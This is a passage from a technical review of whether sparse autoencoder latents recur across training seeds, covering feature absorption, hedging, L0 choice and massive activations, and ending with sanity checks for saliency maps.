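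On real activations from Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of 0.80 with TopK SAEs. This figure is not directly comparable to the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found on the same model, because PW-MCC is an average similarity, while the 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size and reported the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The average similarity between runs ranged from 0.51 for the rarest latents, active at most 2.4 times in a million tokens, to 0.96 for the most common ones. When a language model rated how similar the labels of matched latents were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 10, the scores rose from 1.7 for the least similar directions to 8.3 for the most similar. Latents that reappear therefore tend to get similar labels, although both labels come from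 the same procedure and could contain the same mistake.

### The latents that return

An average over a whole dictionary does not tell a researcher which latents to trust. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated a separate probability for each one. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They took one SAE as the reference and counted how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction. With $e_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$ in the reference SAE and $e_j^{(s)}$ that of latent $j$ in SAE number $s$, the estimated probability that latent $i$ reappears is

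$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i,e_j^{(s)}\big)\ge 0.7\Big\}.$$

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few latents were near that average. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues call these stable. They call latents that reappeared in at most 5% of the runs unstable, and these made up about 10%.

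They then tested the two groups separately by deleting latents from the SAE's reconstruction, putting the result back into GPT-2 in place of the original activation, and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. Unstable latents are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so they deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still worsened the model's predictions much less.

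Part of this result is unsurprising. SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the directions that contribute most to it should appear whatever the starting weights. But the SAE was not trained to preserve GPT-2's predictions, so the damage to those predictions is some evidence that the network uses what the stable latents carry, though not that any particular label is correct. Labels for unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents, whose labels were more often about phrases. Given only the text of a label, GPT-5 could tell which group the latent came from 88% of the time.

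Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents of one SAE together occupy a region of the activation space with fewer dimensions than the stable latents do, and that nearly the same region appears in every run, so unstable latents are not simply noise. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, using 100 true directions, of which 80 were unrelated to one another and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 in almost every run but the 20 only about a quarter of the time, although they kept finding something close to the same plane. Many different sets of axes can describe a plane equally well, and SAEs seem to choose different ones in different runs. For such latents, the plane is the recurring unit to interpret, and a label for a single latent describes only one of many equally good choices of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable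 latent in a real model arises this way.

More training makes runs agree more, up to a point. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations with one trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2, using a design closely related to TopK, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of the latents matched under Paulo and Belrose's strict rule. With 50 million tokens, 29% matched. Two SAEs can thus reconstruct activations about equally well with largely different latents, and some of the disagreement in earlier work may have come from too little data. But not all disagreement disappears with more data. In Gerasimov and colleagues' setting, the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

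The training recipe matters at least as much. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the size of an SAE's weights. On a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the share of live latents that reappeared in other seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering with a latent also produced text that fitted its label 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. But the penalty left only about 1,700 of the 16,384 latents live, and more than a third of those in the steering sample had no usable label and were left out of the comparison. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from a better dictionary size, which would fit Song and colleagues' result with surplus latents.

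A training recipe can also increase agreement between seeds while reducing accuracy. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, standard SAEs had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but with a similar number of latents active, they accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Choosing between the two by stability alone would favour the less accurate one. The ranking also differs between studies, as Song and colleagues found standard SAEs less stable than TopK. Seed agreement is therefore more useful for comparing latents within one recipe than for comparing recipes.

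### A theory that predicts agreement

In all the experiments so far, researchers measured agreement and then interpreted it. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) instead starts with an assumption about what networks represent and works out how much SAEs should agree if that assumption is true.

They assume that the network's representation of any text is a sum of at most $K$ directions, which they call atoms, from one large dictionary of $M$. They also require the atoms to be distinct enough that the active ones can be recovered from the sum. If the texts cover every combination of $K$ atoms thoroughly enough, no other dictionary describes them as compactly. A smaller dictionary that still described every text exactly would need at least twice as many directions for some texts.

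Real SAEs have far fewer latents than there could be atoms, so Peng and colleagues' second theorem concerns dictionaries that are too small. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which atom $i$ is active, and number the atoms from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents that comes close to the best possible reconstruction will contain atom $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j=m+1}^{M}p_j$$

for some constant $C$. In words, an atom must be common compared with the total of everything the dictionary has no room for. The proof needs the SAE to use the right $K$, and it needs any two atoms to appear separately some of the time.

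Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and could invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". That would be no improvement on having "tree" and "sidewalk", so the ordinary words are better even in a small vocabulary.

It follows that many latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different texts should share the atoms that occur often in both sets of texts. A large enough SAE should also contain general features together with their special cases, such as a feature for music and one for jazz. This last prediction contradicts a widespread belief that, as SAEs grow, general features split into narrower ones and do not return.

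Peng and colleagues tested the predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. One pair of collections separated sources built from Wikipedia from those that were not. They also ran principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most, on the same collections. Its directions matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.

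Comparing the latents with principal components makes the 40% match between latents much more informative, because it tests the rival explanation that the text collections are so similar that any method would find the same directions in both. If that were so, the principal components should have matched about as often as the latents, and they did not. Deriving a prediction beforehand helps in a different way, because without one, someone who believes the features are real can attribute high agreement to the features and low agreement to poor training, and no result counts against the belief. The atomic theory did risk failure, since it would have counted against the theory if the latents of small SAEs had vanished from the larger ones. Its success therefore gives some support to the assumption that representations are sparse sums, which agreement between seeds alone cannot do.

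It is less clear how strongly these results support the theory. The theory predicts that "many" latents will persist, but not that 70% will, and the number its theorem guarantees becomes a smaller fraction of the dictionary as the dictionary grows. The evidence for the third prediction is mixed. The two largest sizes were best at recovering both general and special features, and a latent for words beginning with "a" faded in mid-sized SAEs and returned in larger ones, as predicted. But the fading disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, so it had more to do with the limit on active latents than with dictionary size. Principal components are also a fairly easy baseline to beat. They show what the overall spread of the data would produce, but they cannot reveal an artifact specific to sparse dictionaries. Peng and colleagues also have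 not yet tested the theory on the inner layers of language models, which most SAE research studies.

### Matching directions and matching effects

Nearly all of these studies treat two latents as the same if they point in the same direction. That isn't enough for someone who deletes a latent to change a network's behaviour, because two latents can add the same direction on different inputs. Li (November 2026) tested matched latents by their effects in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*.

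Li used two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which convert an image into one vector for each small patch. For each of three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, Li trained five SAEs and paired 128 latents from each with their partners in the other four, making 2,560 pairs. Li deleted a latent from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded the change in the output, $\delta$. Doing the same with the partner gave a second change, $\delta'$. The pair passed if

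$$\frac{\sum\lVert\delta'-\delta\rVert^2}{\sum\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\le 0.25,$$

where the sums run over 500 images that Li had not used in training. The difference between the two effects could thus be at most half the size of the first effect.

The table shows how many pairs matched in direction (encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7) and how many of those also matched in effect.

| Model and layer | Latents active per patch | Matched in direction (of 2,560) | Also matched in effect |
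|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 512 | 304 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 (89%) |

No pair with a weaker match in direction passed, so 12%, 41% and 70% of all pairs passed. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, or when the second SAE had random decoder directions that were fixed during training. For two of the three settings, Li also trained SAEs on random data with the same overall spread as the real activations, and one of 5,120 pairs passed. This is a harder baseline than principal components because it uses the same kind of dictionary.

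A matching direction is therefore necessary in these models but not sufficient, and some algebra shows why. On each patch, a latent adds its direction multiplied by its activity. Let $c$ be the cosine between two decoder directions, $\rho$ the cosine between the latents' activities over all patches, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two latents add, relative to the first, is

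$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Even when two latents are active on the same patches with equal strength ($r=\rho=1$), this value is at most 0.25 only if $c$ is at least 0.875. At the usual cutoff of $c=0.7$, it is 0.6. Two latents can therefore count as the same by the field's standard rule and still add clearly different vectors. Using this formula in place of the full test, Li predicted the outcome wrongly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting. In one case, the latents added similar vectors (0.18) but had clearly different effects on the output (0.45) on three separate sets of images.

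A pass shows that two SAEs have isolated nearly the same part of the activation. But both SAEs were trained the same way, so they could have separated that part from the rest in the same wrong way. Li also tried to check whether latents that pass keep their meaning, by naming each one after the type of object that covered most of the patches where it was active. More than nine in ten latents received no name, because the image annotations covered whole objects and few latents corresponded to a whole object. Whether a latent with the same effect in two SAEs also deserves the same label in both is still untested for these models.

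## Errors that every training run repeats

SAEs trained from different seeds can share an error because every run minimises the same training objective, usually reconstruction error with a limit or penalty on how active the latents are. If the dictionary with the lowest loss is not the true one, better training makes the runs agree more closely on the same wrong dictionary.

### Two features and one active latent

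Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" by perpendicular unit vectors $f_0$ and $f_1$. Half of the inputs are about animals other than dogs, and their activation is $f_0$. The other half are about dogs, which are also animals, so their activation is $f_0+f_1$. An SAE with two latents and no bias terms has to reconstruct these activations with only one latent active at a time.

The true dictionary $\{f_0, f_1\}$ rebuilds $f_0$ perfectly, but it can supply only one of the two parts of $f_0+f_1$, which leaves a squared error of 1. The average error is therefore 0.5. Replacing $f_1$ with the mixed direction $m=(f_0+f_1)/\sqrt{2}$ reduces the error to 0, because $m$ rebuilds the dogs and the latent for $f_0$ rebuilds the other animals.

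No other pair of latents reaches zero error, because that requires one latent along each of the two activations. Every run that reaches the optimum therefore finds the same dictionary, and PW-MCC, the measure of agreement between runs, is 1. Yet the cosine between $m$ and $f_1$ is only 0.71. The uniqueness theorem that Song and colleagues adapted does not rule this out, because the true dictionary cannot reconstruct the data perfectly within the limit.

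If two latents may be active at once, both dictionaries have zero error, but the mixed one still has a lower sparsity penalty. With the true dictionary, the latents' total activity is 1 for other animals and 2 for dogs, an average of 1.5. With the mixed dictionary it is 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, an average of 1.21. This follows from the triangle inequality: unit directions can add up to a vector only if their total activity is at least the vector's length, and a single latent pointing along the vector reaches that minimum. A penalty on the number of active latents gives the same ranking, with averages of 1.5 for the true dictionary and 1 for the mixed one.

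The error would be hard to notice. The latent $m$ activates on every dog and on nothing else, so "dog" correctly describes its activations, but steering with it would also add "animal". The latent for $f_0$ would look like an animal detector because all its examples are animals, although it does not activate on dogs. Two runs would pass Li's test perfectly, since deleting $m$ removes the same vector in both.

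The activations alone cannot show that the mixed dictionary is wrong, because a network with one direction for dogs and another for all other animals would produce the same activations. The mixed dictionary is wrong because, by assumption, later layers of this network use $f_0$ and $f_1$ separately. Discovering that would require evidence about those layers.

### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this kind of mixture in trained SAEs and named it feature absorption. They built activations from four perpendicular features and trained an SAE with four latents and a penalty on total activity. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 occur only when feature 0 did. The latent for feature 0 kept its correct direction but stopped activating whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent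 for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this case.

Their main example from a real model is about spelling. Gemma 2 2B can name the first letter of a word, and a linear probe can recover the letter from the model's activations. In one SAE on layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of S words it activates on with the share of its activations that are on S words, is 0.81. But it does not activate on some S words that the probe classifies correctly, including "short". Latent 1085, which responds to various spellings of "short", activates on that word instead.

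Latent 1085's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Deleting it did far more damage to the model's choice of first letter than deleting any other latent. When the researchers removed the S component from latent 1085 and repeated the deletion, the effect disappeared. The model was using the information that "short" starts with S, which the SAE had moved into the latent for the word.

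Someone labelling latent 6510 from the texts that activate it most would see words that start with S, but not the exceptions. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary did not eliminate it. They did not compare SAEs trained with different random seeds. The training objective gives a reason to expect exceptions in every run, but the exceptions could differ between runs because they may depend on which words get their own latent.

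### Too few latents

A dictionary that is too small produces a different error, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied first in SAEs with a single latent. Suppose that "animal" occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with "dog" in 10%, and that the other inputs contain neither. Let the latent point along $\cos\theta\, f_0+\sin\theta\, f_1$. Its average squared error is

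$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1\,(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

A latent that points exactly along $f_0$, with $\theta=0$, has an error of 0.10. The lowest error is about 0.07, at an angle of about 17 degrees, where the latent contains 30% as much $f_1$ as $f_0$. The dog component makes the reconstruction of other animals slightly worse but recovers part of every dog. The plots of the loss for this case show a single minimum, and adding a sparsity penalty does not move it. Runs from different seeds should therefore end at the same mixture.

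Correlation between two features is enough to cause hedging, even if neither implies the other, although a strong sparsity penalty prevented it in one test with a weak positive correlation. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent acquired a negative component of the missing feature.

Increasing dictionary size reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries of increasing size, were designed to reduce absorption, but they show more hedging because their innermost dictionaries are very small.

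To look for hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent contained a piece of a missing feature, a new latent for that feature should cause the old one to lose that piece. They measured how far the old latents moved along the directions of the new ones, compared with random directions, and trained an unextended copy on the same text as a control. On Gemma 2 2B, the movement was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. It remained above the random level in every SAE they tested, up to 65,536 latents.

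### Too few active latents

Even a dictionary with a latent for every feature will mix features if L0 is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 correlated features, with 11 active at a time on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built directly from the 50 true directions and restricted to the same L0. Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and the correct dictionary would look worse on such a plot.

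In a smaller test with five features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started the SAE at the correct dictionary but set L0 to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2. Training still moved the SAE away from that dictionary, so a bad starting point did not cause the error.

They prove that this must happen in a simplified TopK SAE, with perpendicular features, no biases, and the same directions in encoder and decoder. Suppose latent $i$ tilts slightly toward feature $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$. On some inputs latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is present, but the limit leaves no room for feature $j$'s own latent. Call this event $A$. There the tilt recovers a little of the missing feature, and the error falls in proportion to $\varepsilon$. On other inputs the error rises at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is far smaller when $\varepsilon$ is small. With $m_i$ and $m_j$ as the strengths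 of the two features, the slope of the expected error at the correct dictionary is

$$-2\,\Pr(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A].$$

This is negative whenever some inputs contain more active features than the limit allows. The correct dictionary is then not a local minimum, and gradient training moves away from it. The same proof includes a worked case with the half-and-half inputs from the animal example. Keeping one latent at $f_1$ and making the other an equal mixture cuts the error from 0.5 to 0.25, and letting both latents change brings it to 0.

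Correcting L0 later in training may not fix the errors caused by a wrong starting value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training an SAE with an L0 of 2 and raised it to the correct 11, but the SAE kept many wrong latents. It did learn the true features when they lowered L0 from 20 to 11.

Their proposed diagnostic uses the fact that latents that contain pieces of the same features are less perpendicular to one another. The researcher trains SAEs at several values of L0 and computes the average absolute cosine between latents in each dictionary,

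$$c_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{\binom{h}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\big|\cos(d_i,d_j)\big|,$$

where $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ the decoder direction of latent $i$. On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In the animal example it is 0 for the true dictionary and 0.71 for the mixed one, so it detects an error that perfect agreement between runs would hide. It does assume that the true features are nearly perpendicular, and related concepts in a real network may not be.

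In tests on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 just above that level also did best on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks in which a probe classifies texts using only a few latents. The benchmark result is the more persuasive evidence because it does not assume perpendicular features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that L0 should be about 200 to 250 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, but most public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100. They acknowledge that some of the curves are flat over a wide range, so the diagnostic is better at ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one.

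### Whether mixed latents recur

Song and colleagues are more hopeful and recommend using agreement between runs to choose $k$, the number of active latents. They write that too much or too little sparsity lowers both this agreement and similarity to the truth. If so, mixing caused by a low L0 should make runs disagree more.

They tested wrong values of $k$ on artificial data with 40 features, 8 of them active at a time. Similarity to the truth peaked at $k=8$ and fell faster below that value than above it. They report no agreement scores for this experiment, but they warn that high agreement combined with poor reconstruction may mean $k$ is too low.

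Correlated features may account for the difference between the two papers. Song and colleagues drew the active features at random for each data point, so no features tended to occur together. With too few active latents, an SAE trained on such data still has to merge or drop some features, but no merger is much better than the others, so different seeds can lead to different ones. When features are correlated, the correlations determine which merger gives the lowest error, and they are the same for every seed.

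Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's five-feature tests support the claim about correlation. With an L0 of 1.8, latents took on positive components of positively correlated features and negative components of negatively correlated ones, and uncorrelated features did not mix. Their theorem would not predict this. Feature strengths are positive, so its formula implies positive mixing whenever two features occur together, whatever their correlation. The trained SAEs had biases, which the theorem leaves out. A bias can account for the average activation, so probably only the correlations cause the mixing.

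No published study seems to have measured seed agreement separately for wrongly mixed latents. The claim that they recur in real models is therefore an inference from the training objective. The claim should hold where the objective has one best wrong answer, and fail where many wrong answers are about equally good. Gerasimov and colleagues studied an example of the second case, in which SAEs got artificial features in a shared plane wrong in a different way in each run.

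Researchers could make the missing measurement with SynthSAEBench, a collection of artificial activations that *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses to check evaluation metrics. One version has 16,384 known features, with hierarchies and correlations among them. They could train several SAEs on it with different seeds and too low an L0, find the latents that mix known features, and check whether the same mixtures recur across seeds.

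Some evidence already suggests that choosing L0 by agreement leads to low values. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 20 to 640 and got the highest agreement for TopK SAEs at 80, well below Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's estimate of 200 to 250. Song and colleagues used larger dictionaries, but these should need a higher L0, so dictionary size does not explain the gap. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that only about 16% of live latents were stable across seeds at $k=256$, far fewer than at 64 or 128. It also reports that near-duplicate latents were rare at every $k$, although Song and colleagues blame them for instability at high $k$.

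The same study compared the activity of latents that did recur at $k=64$ with that of their partners. The correlation was 0.95 for the tenth of latents with the closest neighbours in their own dictionary and 0.87 for the most isolated tenth. Closeness between latents counts as a sign of mixing under $c_{\text{dec}}$, so latents that look suspicious by that measure can agree very well across seeds. However, these latents may be close because they represent related concepts.

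### Agreement produced by a penalty

How much SAEs agree also depends on which dictionary the training objective favors among those that reconstruct equally well. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a case where this preference has a very large effect. Language models produce a few unusually large values, called massive activations, in certain dimensions at certain tokens, often the first in the text. In the middle layers of the models Delisle and Tan examined, these values put 70% to 99.9% of all variation along one direction, the first principal component (PC1).

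Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much deleting each one worsened the model's predictions. Across whole dictionaries, they found a weak positive relation between a latent's importance and its recurrence in other runs, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents matter more to predictions. In seven of ten models, however, the relation reversed at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

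The explanation is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Let $v$ be its direction and $a$ a positive amount of it. A single latent along $v$ is enough. But two latents $d_\pm=\cos\theta\,v\pm\sin\theta\,u$, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$, work just as well, because their $u$ components cancel:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-)=a\,v.$$

A TopK SAE limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so training does not favor any particular value of $u$ or $\theta$. Different seeds produce different solutions.

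Deleting one latent of such a pair destroys the cancellation and leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At an angle of 80 degrees this is about $8a^2$, whereas deleting both latents leaves only $a^2$. Much of these latents' apparent importance therefore comes from deleting them one at a time. Delisle and Tan checked this in four models by deleting only the part of each top latent that lies outside PC1, which caused 88% to 100% of the damage.

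They then added a penalty on total activity to the TopK objective. This should favour the single latent, which needs a total activity of only $a$, while the pair needs $a/\cos\theta$. In GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Reconstruction hardly changed, with the unexplained share of the variation outside PC1 falling by less than one percentage point from 13.9%. The average number of active latents fell from 64.0 to 63.5.

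With the penalty, latents partly aligned with PC1 (a squared cosine between 0.01 and 0.3) still filled 73% of the top 50, down from 94%. Their number in the dictionary grew from about 65 to about 1,300, and the share of them that recurred rose from 3% to 72%. Someone who saw only the agreement scores might wrongly conclude that the penalty had replaced the unstable latents with a single correct one.

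The network and its activations were the same throughout. Without the penalty, many dictionaries have the same loss, and each seed ends up with a different one. The penalty gives some of those dictionaries a lower loss than others, so every seed moves toward them. This explains the agreement whether or not GPT-2 uses the latents the penalty selects, so the penalty is a shared bias that limits what agreeing runs can show, however many there are.

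The animal example suggests that the new latents may combine PC1 with other content. When an SAE rebuilds an activation that contains both, it incurs the smallest penalty on total activity by using a latent that points along their sum. Such a latent is partly aligned with PC1, which would explain why partly aligned latents became twenty times as common, although Delisle and Tan did not test this explanation. They found that standard SAEs, which rely on an activity penalty alone, had 95% to 100% agreement among their top 50 latents in all eight models compared. An activity penalty also produced absorption in this type of SAE in the four-feature test.

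An increase in agreement between seeds is more convincing when something else improves with it, because the other improvement is evidence that agreement can't provide. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan removed PC1 from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. Without any activity penalty, 73% of GPT-2's top 50 latents now recurred. Reconstruction of the remaining variation improved in every model, by up to 34%. The researchers also tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by patching five of the top 50 latents. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia 1.4B, but it reached only 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

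Shared starting weights can also make runs agree. Archetypal SAEs are meant to make runs agree by restricting the directions that latents can take. *Aligned Training* (2026), citing a companion study, attributes the gain in stability to the runs' shared initialization rather than to the restriction.

### Latents that match but never activate

A latent can match a true feature's direction yet never activate when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that represents 22 features in 8 dimensions and found a latent with a closely matching direction for every feature. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching latents were never active when their feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 were never active, and some inactive latents had cosine similarities as high as 0.9998 with their feature's direction.

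One cause is that the toy model stores some pairs of features in opposite directions. The usual score, like PW-MCC, ignores the sign of the cosine, so a single latent can match both features while being active for only one of them. Bal also looked for 83 concepts in a public SAE for GPT-2. Seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents was silent. This sample is too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

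## Explanations that stay the same when the model is replaced

Researchers who retrain an SAE on the same network hope to find the same latents again. But if they replace the network, the explanation should change. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds. If a method gives the same explanation for its output as for a trained bird classifier's, the method cannot be describing what the classifier learned.

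### Heat maps from random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test. They were worried because saliency maps resembled the output of edge detectors, simple tools that mark sharp changes of brightness in a picture. An edge detector uses no network, but its output looks like a sensible explanation because people expect a classifier to use the outlines of objects.

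"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compared saliency maps for a trained image classifier before and after its weights were replaced with random numbers. In the cascading version of the test, the researchers started at the output layer and randomised one more block at a time until no learned weights remained, which took 17 steps for the photograph classifier Inception v3. In another version, they randomised a single layer and kept the rest. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks reached more than 95% accuracy on their training set by memorising it, since there was no real relation between images and labels to learn.

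"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses several measures to compare maps. Rank correlation checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. The paper computes it both with and without the signs of the values. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. Another measure compares the directions of edges.

The basic gradient maps changed when the weights did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed. For a network that estimates children's bone age from X-rays, the Guided Backpropagation maps were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully random network. When a network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps for handwritten digits still highlighted most of the digit.

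For methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values, the shape of a bird was still visible in the maps after several blocks of weights had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps remained high when signs were ignored. When signs were included, it fell to zero almost at once, because the maps no longer matched on which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it.

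Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the Guided Backpropagation maps identical even when early layers changed. The original claim that these maps do not change at all is therefore too strong, and the X-ray comparison may also be affected if it used the same code. When Sixt et al. randomised the last layer, which turns the network's processing into a choice of class, the maps did stay identical.

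### Why the maps survive

To compute a gradient, a program works backward from the output, one layer at a time. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The ordinary gradient passes back only through units that were active. Guided Backpropagation also discards every negative gradient it meets:

$$R^{l}=\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

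where $f^l$ is the activation at layer $l$ and $R^{l+1}$ the signal arriving from the layer above.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out what this does in a small network with random weights. Each filter $w$ in its first layer looks at a small patch $y$ of the image and is active only if $w\cdot y>0$. The active filters therefore lean towards the patch, and averaging over all filters, with the inactive ones counted as zero, gives a vector that points exactly along it:

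$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. The ordinary gradient adds up the active filters with output weights that are as often negative as positive, so they cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the positive output weights. The filters then reinforce one another, and their sum is a picture of the patch. Doing this for every patch redraws the input image, whichever class the researcher asks about.

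The effect depends on small patches, because recovering a larger patch takes more filters. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters are enough for a close match on colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels. When every unit took the whole image as input, even 70,000 units recovered it less well than 64 small filters did.

In a trained network, the convolutional layers (the ones made of such filters) ignore some patches, such as those without edges, so the Guided Backpropagation map shows the image with parts missing. The missing parts depend on training but hardly on the class. Nie and colleagues slightly altered a photograph of a panda so that the classifier VGG-16 labeled it a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, but the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. It also stayed almost the same when they kept the trained convolutional layers and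 gave the final layers random weights.

Sixt and colleagues found another cause in methods that pass a quantity called relevance back from the output to the pixels. A common rule passes on only positive contributions, so each step backward multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of the form $C=c\gamma^{T}$. For any starting vector $v$,

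$$Cv=(\gamma^{T}v)\,c.$$

The vector $v$ holds everything that comes from the output side, including the choice of class, but it affects only the number $\gamma^{T}v$, not the pattern $c$. Researchers rescale heat maps before displaying them, which removes that number.

An invented example shows how fast the relevance vectors for two classes can become similar. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. One class starts with all its relevance in the first unit and the other class with all its relevance in the second, so their vectors have a cosine of 0. The cosine is 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two, and 0.997 after three.

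In VGG-16, the positive-only rule gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph. This theorem does not cover Guided Backpropagation, because that method discards values in a way that no fixed matrix can describe. For that case, Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' analysis. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a theory that covers both cases with milder assumptions. Of the modified methods Sixt and colleagues tested, only DeepLIFT avoided the problem. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, its maps converged too.

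### Objections to the test

Similar maps do not always mean that the method is at fault. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing there. A trained network uses it, and a random network responds to it because there is nothing else to respond to, so correct maps of both would highlight the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers use in the test. To separate the effect of the weights, they average over tasks:

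$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big(S(x;M_t)-S(x;M')\big)\Pr(T=t\mid X=x)$$

where $S(x;M)$ is the map for image $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random one. The original test corresponds to including only the usual task for each set of images.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which they knew what part of the image a correct map should highlight. In one, each image contains a digit and a rectangle or circle, and some networks learn to name the digit while others learn to name the shape. In another, two small photographs appear together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso matters for the label. The Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient to Guided Backpropagation.

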